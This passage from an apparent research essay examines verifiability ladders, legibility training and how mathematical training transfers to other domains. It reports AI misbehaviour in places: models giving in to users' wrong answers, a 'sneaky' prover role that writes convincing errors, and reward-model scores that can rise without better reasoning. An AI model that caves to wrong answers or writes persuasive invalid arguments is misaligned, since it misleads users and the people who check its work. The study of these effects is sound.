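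Nearly all popular benchmarks of the past decade meet the first four criteria, according to Wei. *Benchmarking Real Work* complains that tasks that are hard to grade tend to be left out of benchmarks. Experiments in the more checkable domains can therefore use existing test sets, while those in the less checkable domains will probably need new material. An experimenter who relies on existing benchmarks for scientific argument or policy analysis may end up with only the few questions in those domains that are easy to grade.

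### Why a single ladder may not exist

People often discuss verifiability as if it were one scale. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy writes that the more verifiable a task is, the more amenable it is to automation. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) classes mathematics, software engineering and formal reasoning as verifiable, and complex applications in areas such as healthcare as hard to verify.

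The objection is that "hard to verify" covers many different problems. *Benchmarking Real Work* separates tasks whose goal is unclear from tasks whose goal is clear but where success is hard to judge. Even with a clear goal, the check may be expensive, slow, dangerous or incomplete, or experts may disagree. These problems have different remedies. Money can buy more expert time, but it can't settle a question of taste or make a ten-year outcome arrive sooner. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reaches a similar conclusion from tests in physics and biology. The resources needed for checking relative to solving varied so much between kinds of task that the paper describes verification ability as "not a single scalar capability".

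Two reasonable criteria can rank the same domain differently. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, predicted which texts people would favour in seven fields, including mathematics, code, law and humour. They measured how much of the predictable preference a set of programs could capture, which they call verifiable, and how much they could capture by adding criteria stated in words, which they call articulable. The two scores had a correlation of 0.63 across tasks, but for humour, stated criteria captured most of what made jokes popular even though programs captured little of it.

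Spangher and colleagues studied preference, so their figures can't rank domains by how well correctness can be checked. They do suggest that a task's field is a poor guide to the task itself. The share of preference that neither programs nor stated criteria captured ranged from 8% to 26% across the mathematics tasks and from 8% to 28% across the software tasks, so the spread within each field was much larger than any difference between the two.

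### Comparing only what has a clear order

The objection rules out an order that depends on one hidden choice of criterion, but some comparisons survive it. A *partial order* ranks one domain above another only if it does at least as well on every component and better on at least one. If each domain does better on some component, the partial order leaves them unranked. Writing $v_i(A)$ for the verifiability of domain $A$ on component $i$, with higher values for easier checking,

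$$
A \succ B \iff v_i(A)\ge v_i(B)\ \text{for every } i,\ \text{and}\ v_j(A)>v_j(B)\ \text{for some } j
$$

Adding the components into a single score would instead require deciding how many hours of expert time count as much as one percentage point of error. The definition of verifiability doesn't determine that weighting. The partial order avoids the choice because $A$ ranks above $B$ exactly when $A$ has the higher total under every set of positive weights.

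The table below ranks the five rungs on two components, where 1 is the most verifiable. The ranks are invented but plausible. They are based on the assumptions that an expert grades the natural-language proofs, the code has three tests, checking a scientific argument means repeating the experiment, and a panel reads the policy analysis.

| Rung | Rank by error rate of the check | Rank by cost of the check |
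|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | 1 | 1 |
| Natural-language proofs | 2 | 3 |
| Code with partial tests | 3 | 2 |
| Scientific argument | 4 | 5 |
| Policy analysis | 5 | 4 |

The two rankings agree on eight of the ten pairs. Formal proofs rank above everything else, and both natural-language proofs and code rank above both scientific argument and policy analysis. The partial order leaves natural-language proofs unranked against code, and scientific argument unranked against policy analysis, so the domains fall into three levels instead of five.

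Each added component can leave more pairs of domains unranked. If the rankings on all six components were unrelated, the chance that two domains would rank in the same order on every component would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 32, so on average only about 0.3 of the ten pairs could be ranked. The real number should be higher, since cheap checks also tend to be fast, but nobody seems to have measured all six components for these five domains. If the measurements left most pairs unranked, it would be better to present the results as five separate tests than as a single ordering by verifiability.

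### Hard cases

A short proof approved by a referee belongs on the second rung, and a program with three tests belongs on the third. The referee reads every line, while the tests try only three inputs, so the proof probably does better on error rate and coverage. The program does better on cost and delay, because the tests run in a second and the referee may need an afternoon. The proposed order puts the proof higher, which is reasonable for someone who cares mostly about reliability, but someone choosing tasks for large-scale training would probably put the program higher.

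Formal proofs belong at the top only if the judge's question is whether the proof establishes the theorem *as written*, because that is all a proof checker confirms. Suppose someone wants to prove that a sorting program works, but the formal statement requires only that its output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this requirement, and a flawless proof can establish that it does. The checker makes almost no errors and covers the whole proof, but it does not check whether the statement means what its author intended. To find that out, someone has to compare the formal statement with an informal description, which is much closer to reading a natural-language proof.

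A policy forecast can be easier to check than most of the science ranked above it. If an analysis predicts that unemployment will be above 5% next month, anyone can look up the official figure when it comes out. The prediction is either right or wrong, and the check is easy, accurate and soon available. But the check doesn't cover the argument, and a bad argument can lead to a correct prediction. Forecasts that give probabilities are harder to check. A 70% chance of rain is not wrong just because the day stays dry, so judging such forecasts requires many of them. If the policy domain contained only short-term forecasts, it would be fairly verifiable but would leave out most of what policy analysis is for.

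Scientific claims that other laboratories have already replicated have a similar advantage. Those laboratories have already spent the money and time to check them, so finding out whether a claim is true takes only a search. Such a claim might do better than code with three weak tests on cost, delay and error rate. But the replication supports the claim, not necessarily a model's argument for it. The judges may also remember the result, and then we can learn little about the text from their accuracy.

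In each of these cases, the rank depends on the particular task and check. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats the effort needed for verification as a property of the individual claim. In a logic puzzle about who owns which pet, one clue may be enough to refute the claim that the Dane owns the dog, while refuting a different claim may take many clues combined. Each level of the ordering therefore needs a written specification of what kind of output it contains, what "correct" means there, and who or what does the checking.

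### How a ranking can build in its own result

Ordering the domains by the judges' results would guarantee a decline, even if verifiability had no effect on those results. For example, policy analysis would be ranked as the least verifiable domain simply because judges did worst on the trained model's policy analyses.

Suppose judges' true balanced accuracy is 65% in all five domains, but chance moves the measured figures to 68%, 66%, 65%, 64% and 62%. Ordering the domains by these figures would show a steady six-point decline in accuracy, even though the domains don't truly differ.

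Measuring the gain instead of the accuracy doesn't solve this problem. If domains are ordered by judges' accuracy on the legibility-trained model's outputs, luck that raises a domain's rank also raises its measured gain, which exaggerates any decline in gain across the order. If they are ordered by judges' accuracy on the comparison model's outputs, luck that raises a domain's rank lowers its measured gain, which can hide a real decline.

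Fresh outputs would remove the shared luck, but using the same judges for both the ranking and the results could still bias the comparison. Contractors who know no economics will probably do badly at judging policy analysis whatever the model writes. That would put policy analysis at the bottom of the ranking and may also keep the gain there close to zero. The experimenter therefore has to set the order using other outputs and other judges, before seeing any results.

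The ranking also depends on which outputs are checked. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* reports on 12 models that each tried to reproduce a published AI experiment, and grades each attempt against 14 requirements. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that there would have been almost nothing to grade, and the task would have looked unverifiable. When later models produced partial solutions, the same requirements separated better attempts from worse ones. Ranking domains on one weak model's outputs could therefore make a domain look uncheckable when the model was bad at it. Using outputs from several models and from people would reduce this risk.

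Yang and colleagues used an independent order to study whether language models give up their answers when a user pushes a wrong one. For their logic puzzles, they measured verification cost as the smallest number of clues that refutes the user's answer, which a solver program calculated when they built each puzzle. The models ended up adopting the wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations when one clue was enough to refute it, and in 29.7% when at least four were needed.

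The pattern did not hold for questions with no checkable answer. The models endorsed an exact figure for an unknowable quantity in only 8.0% of conversations, and one side of a contested policy in 13.1%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to training that discourages false precision and taking sides. If they had ranked the questions by how often models gave in, they would have rated unknowable quantities nearly as easy to check as one-clue puzzles and missed this exception. Similarly, when they sorted problems by whether a model could solve them, they used the model's answers from other conversations about the same problem, so that no reply both classified a problem and counted toward the result.

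### Fixing the order and testing alternatives

An experimenter can set the order in advance by measuring each component on a separate sample of outputs, with specialists who take no part in the main test:

| Component | A way to measure it |
|---|---|
| Fact of the matter | Two experts separately write marking procedures; count the outputs on which the procedures differ |
| Error rate | Hide outputs with known answers among the rest; count the wrong verdicts |
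| Expert agreement | Several experts judge the same outputs without conferring; compare their verdicts |
| Cost | Record the working hours and money spent per verdict |
| Delay | Record the time from the finished output to the verdict |
| Coverage | Plant an error in each part of an output; count the parts where it changes the verdict |

These measurements will contain errors of their own, so differences too small to distinguish from chance should count as ties. The experimenter then ranks the rungs on each component and reports how well the rankings agree. Spearman's rank correlation does this for two rankings. It is 1 when they are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. For $n$ items without ties, where $d$ is the difference between an item's two ranks,

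$$
\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}
$$

In the earlier table of error rates and costs, the differences are 0, −1, 1, −1 and 1. Their squares add up to 4, so

$$
\rho = 1-\frac{6\times 4}{5\times 24}=0.8
$$

Five items are too few for this correlation to be strong evidence of agreement. Of the 120 ways to order five items, eight would agree with a given ranking at least this well, so two unrelated rankings would do so about one time in fifteen. The correlation also doesn't show which pairs of items the rankings order differently. It is best to report the correlation for all fifteen pairs of components, together with the partial order.

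The last step is to repeat the main analysis under every defensible order, meaning every complete order that never contradicts the partial order. In the example there are four, because either of the two unranked pairs can go either way. Suppose the gains turn out to be 10 points for formal proofs, 4 for natural-language proofs, 7 for code, 2 for scientific argument and 3 for policy analysis. The last column below correlates a rung's position with its gain, so −1 means an unbroken decline:

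| Order of the rungs after formal proofs | Gains, starting with formal proofs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Natural-language proofs, code, science, policy | 10, 4, 7, 2, 3 | −0.8 |
| Code, natural-language proofs, science, policy | 10, 7, 4, 2, 3 | −0.9 |
| Natural-language proofs, code, policy, science | 10, 4, 7, 3, 2 | −0.9 |
| Code, natural-language proofs, policy, science | 10, 7, 4, 3, 2 | −1.0 |

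Someone who chose the last order after seeing the results could report a perfect decline. The gain is largest for formal proofs and smallest for scientific argument and policy analysis under all four orders, so this pattern doesn't depend on the choice of order. The experimenter can't attribute the three-point difference between natural-language proofs and code to verifiability, because those two domains have no agreed order.

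Even a decline that holds under every order would not show which component caused it, because five rungs are too few to separate the effects of six components. Separating them would take comparisons in which only one component changes, such as giving judges more or fewer tests for the same program. Rungs may also differ in how hard the outputs are to produce and how hard they are for a weak judge to check, and a defensible order does not control for either.

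## Why the gains might carry over, and what transfer studies have found

An order of domains doesn't explain why training on mathematics should help judges in any of the others. The argument that it should has three premises:

1. Legibility training teaches a model general habits, such as writing out every step, stating assumptions and leaving no gaps.
2. These habits help judges in any domain.
3. The model keeps the habits in domains where nobody rewards it for them.

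The argument has some appeal. Readers could spot the mistake about Bart's logs because the solution stated how many days it counted in November. A model that explained a heating subsidy the same way would give the number of households and the cost per household before the total cost. A reader who knew the number of households was wrong could then reject the total. But the argument needs all three premises, and there are reasons to doubt each.

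### How the argument could fail

The first premise could fail because a habit and its usual appearance tend to go together in the training data. A solution with one short equation per line usually includes every step, so rewarding either trait also rewards the other, and the model may learn only the layout of mathematical solutions. In Kim and Lee's library problem, for example, the translator's solution was tidy but left out the deciding addition.

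*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of this kind of ambiguity. It examined whether human feedback would generalise to situations where people can't give it reliably, using 69 tests, in eight categories, of how reward models handle examples unlike their training data. By default, the reward models favoured personas that resemble internet text rather than learning to score how well a response followed instructions. Methods that read the models' internal representations generalised better than ordinary fine-tuning, but still often failed to separate following instructions from other behaviour that accompanied it. The study shows that training data can fit several rules, and that a model may not learn the one its trainers intended. Because it tested models that score text rather than write it, it doesn't show what a prover would learn.

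A prover might also learn to write solutions that suit one particular small verifier. The 2024 experiment gives some evidence against this, since the solutions also helped contractors who took no part in the training. But the contractors judged only arithmetic, where a person and a small model can check much the same things. If the verifier gave high scores to solutions that repeat the numbers in the question, that would help people check arithmetic but do little to help them check a policy analysis. The choice of verifier does seem to matter. In a preliminary run with a verifier a third of the size, Kim and Lee saw only limited improvement in how the solutions read.

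The second premise depends on what the judge knows. Anyone can check that 30 times 5 is 150, but if an analysis assumes that a 10% rise in fuel prices cuts driving by 3%, stating the assumption explicitly does little to help a reader who doesn't know the research. Gaps are also harder to define outside mathematics. A calculation is complete when each line follows from the ones before it, whereas a policy analysis can meet that standard and still leave out an affected group or a better alternative. A tidy series of steps may also make readers less likely to ask what is missing.

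The third premise may not hold, because a model can have a habit in one setting and not in another. Every prompt in the 2024 training contained a word problem and told the prover to be helpful or sneaky. A request for a policy analysis contains neither, so the model may not write the way it learned to. The experimenter could add the "helpful" instruction to prompts in every domain, but would then have to give it to the comparison models as well.

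### What each explanation predicts

If the model learned general habits, the gains should appear in more places than if it learned only a layout:

| Rung | General habits | Layout of mathematical solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | Some gain, for example from named intermediate results | Little or none, because the formal language fixes much of the layout |
| Natural-language proofs | Gain | Gain, if the layout was what helped judges before |
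| Code with partial tests | Gain, for example from stated assumptions about the input | Little |
| Scientific argument | Gain where judges know enough to check the steps | Little, except in calculations |
| Policy analysis | Smaller gain, because judges can check fewer of the steps | None, or a loss if the layout makes bad analyses more convincing |

Both explanations predict less benefit for policy analysis than for natural-language proofs, so observing that decline would not distinguish between them. Retention, which compares the gain from mathematical training with the gain from training in the domain itself, is more informative. If the model has good habits but judges can't check the steps, training on policy analysis would run into the same problem, so both gains would be small and retention could stay high. If the model learned only a layout, training on policy analysis should do much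 better than training on mathematics, and retention would fall.

The third possibility is that the model learned one verifier's preferences. If so, the benefit would depend more on the judge than on the domain. Small models similar to the verifier would benefit in many domains, and people would benefit much less. Using both small models and people as judges would therefore test this explanation too.

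The experimenter could also test the layout explanation directly by having another model rewrite every output in the same layout without adding or removing steps. If the gain disappeared, layout was probably responsible. But a capable rewriting model might add missing steps anyway, so someone would have to compare a sample of the rewrites with the originals.

### The search for a direct test

A limited search of preprints found no study from 2025 or 2026 that trained a model for legibility and then had judges assess its outputs outside mathematics. Such a study may exist, because the search did not cover blogs or forums and could easily have missed work that uses different terms.

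*Beyond Correctness* (Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an exception. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 3,000 mathematics problems. They cut off each of its solutions at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length and gave the first part to a smaller model to finish. The larger model received a reward if the smaller one reached the right answer. This reward had ten times the weight of the reward for the larger model's own answer, so the training strongly favoured reasoning that a weaker model could continue.

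Training the model to help a smaller model did not reduce its accuracy. On GSM8K, the grade-school problems from the 2024 experiment, the starting model scored 89.1%, a version trained for correctness scored 89.4%, and the version trained to help the smaller model scored 92.0%. On the much harder AIME 2024 competition problems, the scores were 9.8%, 11.6% and 14.8%, in the same order. This suggests that writing for a weaker reader doesn't have to involve a legibility tax, meaning a loss of accuracy.

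Lee and colleagues also tested graduate-level science questions. But their main measures were accuracy and whether the most common of many answers was right, and neither measures whether a judge can tell a correct solution from an incorrect one. The training also had no sneaky role, so it didn't teach a verifier to resist convincing errors. A weaker model may continue a solution easily and still fail to detect that it is wrong.

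### Transfer of ability and preference

Other studies have trained models on mathematics and tested them in other domains, but they measure how well the models perform or how much a judge likes their answers, not how legible the answers are. They are still relevant to the third premise because they show whether the effects of mathematical training carry over to other domains at all.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, separated the choice of training prompts from the method of rewarding responses, which usually change together. Every run used 5,000 prompts and the same reinforcement-learning algorithm. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from many subjects collected from the web, open-ended chat requests, or mixtures of these. The reward came either from checking the final answer or from a reward model that scored the whole response without seeing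 a reference answer.

The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base. HumanEval consists of short programming problems. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard consist of open-ended requests, and the score is how often a judge model prefers the response to one from a reference model, with AlpacaEval adjusting for length. The last column divides the gain from mathematics by the gain from chat training:

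| Test | Starting model | Trained on mathematics with known answers | Trained on chat with a reward model | Mathematics gain as a share of chat gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 | 103% |
| AlpacaEval | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 | 45% |
| Arena-Hard | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 | 71% |

Mathematical training helped on all three tests, and on programming it helped as much as chat training did. On open-ended requests it brought a large part of chat training's benefit, but clearly not all. The shares of that benefit were similar for an 8-billion-parameter model, at 95%, 43% and 59%. A second judge model gave lower scores for the open-ended requests, but chat training still scored well ahead.

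*None of these scores measures legibility.* HumanEval measures whether programs work, and the other two tests measure what a judge model prefers. The shares don't measure retention either, because chat training is not training on code. The 103% means only that the two kinds of training helped about equally. On MBPP, another set of short programming problems, the same calculation gives 138% because chat training helped less there.

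The comparison of rewards may matter more for legibility training. When Yin and colleagues kept the mathematics prompts but replaced the answer check with the reward model, the AlpacaEval score rose only from 29.9 to 34.3. On the web questions, the same change raised it from 35.1 to 47.8. They conclude that the choice of reward matters mainly when prompts allow responses to differ in more than the final answer. Legibility training, like the reward model, scores the whole solution, but grade-school problems leave little room for solutions to differ. The prover may get few chances to learn what makes a longer argument easy to check, however good the reward is. This fits the 2024 researchers' expectation that training on a diverse set of domains would generalise better.

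Some of the transfer probably comes from abilities the starting model already had. After training on only 1,000 chat prompts, the model scored 83.5 on HumanEval, about as high as with 5,000. It seems unlikely to have learned much programming from so few chat prompts. A language model has also been trained on a great deal of clear human writing, so a little legibility training might be enough to bring that style out in every domain. But correctness-only training might do the same, and then the comparison between the two trained models would show no gain.

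### Why the transfer studies disagree

The type of training makes a large difference. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on one set of mathematics questions in two ways. One version learned to imitate a larger model's solutions, and the other learned by reinforcement learning from whether its final answers were right. Their results included:

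| Test | Starting model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics helped or did no harm on all four, whereas imitation did serious damage on three. When Yin and colleagues trained their model to imitate mathematical solutions, its score on the science questions also fell, from 43.4 to 10.1. These results are encouraging for legibility training, which uses reinforcement learning. They also suggest that training a model to imitate legible solutions would be a poor substitute.

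Huan and colleagues also looked at which words the training made more or less likely in mathematical solutions. Reinforcement learning mostly affected words that connect steps, such as "but" and "so", while imitation affected many words unrelated to the task. One would expect this if reinforcement learning taught a general way of reasoning. But a text can contain more connecting words without its steps being easier to check.

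To summarise transfer, they define an index that divides the average relative gain on a group of other tests by the average relative gain on mathematics:

$$
\text{transferability index}=\frac{\text{average relative gain on other tests}}{\text{average relative gain on mathematics}}\times 100
$$

The reinforcement-learning model's index of 79.6 for reasoning tasks outside mathematics overstates how broadly the benefit carried over, because nearly all of it comes from one planning test. The score on that test rose from 10.7 to 65.4, a relative gain of 511%, while the relative gains on science, programming and medical questions were 35%, 37% and 7%. Without the planning test, the index would be about 15. A model can score low because it doesn't answer in the expected form, and a low starting score makes the relative gain very large. Measuring gain in percentage points, as the ladder does, avoids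 this problem.

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They first compared 18 existing models with the models they were developed from, on 16 tests of mathematics, code and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes law, finance and medicine. Reinforcement learning had raised accuracy by an average of 2.87 percentage points in the training domains and lowered it by an average of 3.19 points elsewhere. The changes outside the training domains ranged from a fall of 28 points to a rise of 24.

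The gains depended partly on the type of domain. Models trained on mathematics, code or both improved by 11.08 points on mathematics and 5.82 on code, but fell by 0.27 on the knowledge-intensive tests. Hu and colleagues argue that mathematics and code involve fixed logical steps, while law and medicine require more background knowledge and judgement.

The existing models differed in many ways besides their training domains, so the researchers also trained three copies of one 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain. The copy trained on mathematics improved by 3.13 points in that domain but got worse by 1.81 points on the other two combined, because a clear fall on the knowledge-intensive tests outweighed an improvement on code. As training continued, the gap between mathematics and the other domains widened and then levelled off.

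When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematical training with a different starting model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy rose by 6.47 points on mathematics and by 1.41 points in other domains. They treat this as the same result because the gap between the two figures is about as large as before. But the results differ on whether mathematical training helps at all in other domains, since accuracy there fell in the earlier experiment and rose slightly in this one.

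The copy trained on knowledge-intensive questions improved on mathematics but got worse in its own domain, and the same could happen on the ladder. If legibility training on policy analysis made policy analyses harder to judge, retention could have a negative denominator, which would make the ratio meaningless.

The studies disagree partly because they started from different models. Huan and colleagues and Yin and colleagues got their main results from models that had only been pretrained, which are often bad at answering questions of any kind. Hu and colleagues mostly chose models that could already follow instructions. Some of the large gains in the first two studies may therefore come from learning to give a proper answer at all. Yin and colleagues checked this for mathematics and found that only 1.8% of the starting model's answers were correctly reasoned but badly formatted, so formatting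 can't explain much of the improvement there, though it could still matter on other tests.

Starting a legibility experiment from a model that already follows instructions would be sensible. Comparing the legibility-trained model with one trained only for correctness also helps, because any general improvement in answering questions should appear in both.

Across these studies, mathematical training helps more reliably with code than with subjects that need a lot of knowledge. A lack of verifiable answers can't explain the models' poor results in law and medicine, because those tests have answer keys too. Hu and colleagues attribute the results to how similar the reasoning is to mathematics. In a legibility experiment, it would be easy to confuse the effect of lower verifiability with the effect of less similarity to mathematics.

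### When explicit steps help a weaker judge

The evidence most closely related to legibility concerns the second premise, that explicit reasoning helps judges in any domain. Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 models working on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from law-school admissions tests. They measured how useful each model's reasoning was to weaker models and called this *transfer utility*.

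To calculate it, they give a weak model longer and longer beginnings of traces that reached the right answer, have it continue to an answer of its own, and average its accuracy over all the lengths:

$$
\text{transfer utility}(T)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mu_T(x)
$$

Here $\mu_T(x)$ is the weak models' average accuracy after seeing the first $x$ per cent of model $T$'s traces, and $X$ is the set of percentages tested. In an invented example with four lengths, a weak model is right 40% of the time after a quarter of the trace, 60% after half, 80% after three-quarters and 95% after all of it, so the transfer utility is about 69%.

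A trace that stated the answer in its first line would score very well on this measure without explaining anything. Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a second measure, based on when the weak model first gets the answer right. It is high when those points are spread evenly along the traces and low when they cluster, for example because the traces give the answer at the start or the crucial step only at the end. The researchers also recalculated transfer utility using only the part of each trace before the correct answer first appeared, and the ranking of the 12 models stayed broadly the same.

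They then compared transfer utility with how well weak models spotted wrong traces. The table shows, for planted errors, how closely a model's transfer utility was related to Phi-3-Mini's precision, the share of the traces it flagged that really were wrong. The last column removes the effect of trace length:

| Questions | Correlation with precision | Correlation after allowing for length |
|---|---|---|
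| Mathematics | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Science | 0.77 | −0.09 |

For mathematics and logic, models whose reasoning was more useful to weak models (higher transfer utility) also tended to be easier for a weak model to judge. For science, this relationship disappeared after controlling for length, and on natural errors it was negative (−0.71). So transfer utility predicts weak judges' success much better when they can check an argument's steps from the text than when the argument depends on facts they may not know.

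The results for logic were also weaker than they appear in the table. More useful reasoning made the judge less likely to flag correct traces by mistake, but didn't help it find more of the wrong ones. For mathematics it helped with both, although the correlation with precision on natural errors fell from 0.87 to 0.48 after controlling for length. All these correlations are imprecise because they come from only about a dozen models.

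If the pattern is real, the second premise holds for only some arguments. Good habits would help a weak judge with a proof or a logic puzzle but not necessarily with a claim about biochemistry. Human judges who know the subject might do differently, but Roytburg and colleagues did not test people.

Another of their findings favours the third premise. The models ranked similarly on transfer utility in mathematics, science and logic, with an average correlation of 0.81 between the rankings. A model that writes helpful reasoning in one subject therefore tends to do so in the others. Length may explain some of this, because models that write long traces in one subject also do so in the others, and longer traces tend to have higher transfer utility. The models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that changing how a model writes about mathematics would change how it writes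 about science.

The same caution applies to all of these results because the study observed existing models and did not test legibility training. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that raising a model's transfer utility might not make its reasoning easier to monitor.

They also found that, on problems all 12 models had solved, the scores reward models gave to individual traces had almost no correlation with transfer utility (between −0.09 and 0.02). One of these reward models was the one Yin and colleagues used for most of their chat training. A model can therefore earn a better score from it without its reasoning becoming more useful to a weaker reader, which is a reason to be cautious about Yin and colleagues' open-ended scores.

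### How much mathematics would replace training in the domain

Even if the benefit carries over, getting the same result may take much more training on mathematics than on the less verifiable task itself. The only estimate seems to be an informal guess in a comment on a December 2025 forum post. The commenter, Pfau (apparently Jacob Pfau, since the comment links to his page of short posts), guessed that a model most likely needs 3 to 10 times as many training examples when they come from a nearby verifiable task. His example compared training on more olympiad problems with training on a looser question, such as which of two proofs is clearer.

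Pfau's multiplier is a guess with no experiment behind it, and it isn't about legibility training. Pfau also points out that the multiplier would not be constant, because extra training in a narrow domain has diminishing returns. If the guess were right for legibility, matching 1,000 training examples in another domain would take 3,000 to 10,000 mathematics problems. The mathematics problems could still be cheaper. With invented prices of $200 for an expert's verdict on a policy analysis and $1 for a mathematics problem with a known answer, 1,000 policy examples would cost $200,000 and the mathematics problems at most $10,000.

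Using a multiplier also means assuming that enough training on the verifiable task will eventually match training in the domain itself, which may not be true. Yin and colleagues trained one model on 5,000 web questions with known answers and another on 5,000 chat requests. The first scored 35.1 on AlpacaEval and the second 61.2. They compared these with General-Reasoner-4B, which its developers had trained on 46 times as many web questions, and which scored only 30.3. The comparison isn't exact because the developers used a different training procedure, and AlpacaEval measures preference rather than legibility. But if legibility follows the same pattern, there could be domains where no number of mathematics problems would make up for a lack of training in the domain itself.

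## Formal proofs and natural-language proofs

The top two rungs of the ladder are both mathematical proofs, so they are the closest in subject to the training problems. A program can check a formal proof, but a natural-language proof needs a reader. This difference affects what an experimenter can sensibly ask judges to do, and legibility training may well show no gain on formal proofs, where checking is most reliable.

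### What a proof assistant checks

Lean is a proof assistant, which combines a language for writing formal proofs with a program that checks them. The author supplies definitions, a statement and a proof. A finished proof must not contain the keyword "sorry", which marks a gap, or introduce extra axioms.

Even when a proof passes on these terms, the formal statement may not match what its author intended, as with the sorting program that always returns an empty list. For example, an author might want to state that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, but type 1 instead of −1. The formal statement would then cover fewer numbers than the intended claim, but it would still be true, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

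Similar disputes occur in research. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework on which much of particle physics rests, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Proving existence is part of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, argues that the proof establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem excludes. This objection would hold even if the Lean proof were valid. A later post on the same blog, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, complains that the physicists assessing the proof have mainly checked that the Lean version agrees with the claims in prose, though that comparison is a large part of what Lean leaves for people to do.

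### What judges can do with a formal proof

An experimenter could ask judges three different questions about a formal proof:

| Question for the judge | Source of the reference label | What a gain would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Is the proof valid? | Lean | Little, because anyone can run Lean |
| Does the formal statement match the intended claim? | Experts who compare the two | The model writes clearer definitions and statements |
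| What does the proof do, and why does it work? | An answer sheet written by experts | The proof is easier to understand |

If judges can run Lean, they will always be right about validity, whichever model wrote the proof, so the gain will be zero. Forbidding Lean might produce a gain, but only in checking formal proofs without it, which nobody needs to do. If the experimenter keeps only proofs that Lean accepts, there are no incorrect outputs, so balanced accuracy can't be calculated.

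Matching the formal statement to the informal claim is a more useful task, but tests of formal proving usually supply the formal statement, so the model's writing can't affect whether it is right. To measure a gain from legibility training, the experimenter would have to give the model an informal claim and have it write the formal statement too. Experts would then have to label whether the two match, and formal proving would lose most of the reliability that made it the most verifiable domain.

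Questions about how the proof works measure understanding, which matters because a proof that only a computer can follow teaches people very little. But a score for understanding can't be plotted on the same curve as balanced accuracy.

The gain may therefore rise before it falls. Suppose, with invented figures, that judges are asked about validity on the formal rung and that the gains down the ladder are 0, 8, 5, 3 and 1 points. The gain shrinks at every step after the first, yet the rank correlation between position and gain is exactly zero, which on its own would suggest that verifiability made no difference. It would be better to look for a decline from natural-language proofs onwards and report formal proofs separately. A zero on the formal rung doesn't show that good habits failed to transfer, because validity leaves judges no room to improve. If the model learned to name its intermediate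 results, for example, this would show up only in the other two tasks.

### Where the training problems belong

Mathematics marked against an answer key has no obvious place on the ladder. Marking final answers takes little time or effort and is nearly free of error, even when an answer can take several forms. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) introduced IMO-Bench in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*. It is a set of tests at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. They had a language model compare final answers with the known ones, and it agreed with human markers on 791 of 800 solutions (98.9%).

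The training problems are marked by comparing final answers with an answer key, which does not check the argument. Marking natural-language proofs requires checking the reasoning itself. Answer-keyed mathematics does better than natural-language proofs on cost, delay and error rate but worse on coverage, so the partial order does not rank either above the other.

The difference is easy to see in a small example. A problem asks for the smallest value of x + 4/x when x is positive, and a model writes:

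> A sum of two positive terms is smallest when the terms are equal. So x = 4/x, which gives x = 2, and the smallest value is 4.

The answer is right, but the rule in the first sentence is false. For x² + 2/x, it gives a smallest value of about 3.17, although the sum is only 3 when x is 1. The rule works for x + 4/x because those two terms always multiply to 4. A valid argument starts from (x − 2)² ≥ 0, which gives x² + 4 ≥ 4x. Dividing by x gives x + 4/x ≥ 4, with equality when x is 2.

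An answer key labels both the valid and the invalid solution correct because it checks only the final answer. Legibility training would therefore count a verifier as mistaken for giving the invalid solution a low score, and would reward a helpful prover for writing that solution convincingly. Someone grading natural-language proofs would have to reject the invalid solution. A model trained this way on mathematics might start on natural-language proofs having learned that a confident shortcut is good enough.

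How much this matters depends on how often bad arguments reach right answers. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) took contest problems with known answers, kept only the solutions that reached the right answer, and had people grade the reasoning. When a valid argument was also required, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%. These problems are much harder than grade-school arithmetic, where flawed reasoning presumably reaches the right answer less often. An experimenter who used harder mathematics for legibility training, as Kirchner and colleagues suggest, would have more solutions labelled correct despite invalid reasoning.

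### How reliably people grade proofs

Without an answer key, the reference labels for natural-language proofs have to come from readers. Dekoninck and colleagues recruited 13 judges who had taken part in the Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. The judges marked 5,062 proofs by six language models as correct or incorrect. Two judges marked about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. If each judge is wrong at a rate $p$ and their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

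$$
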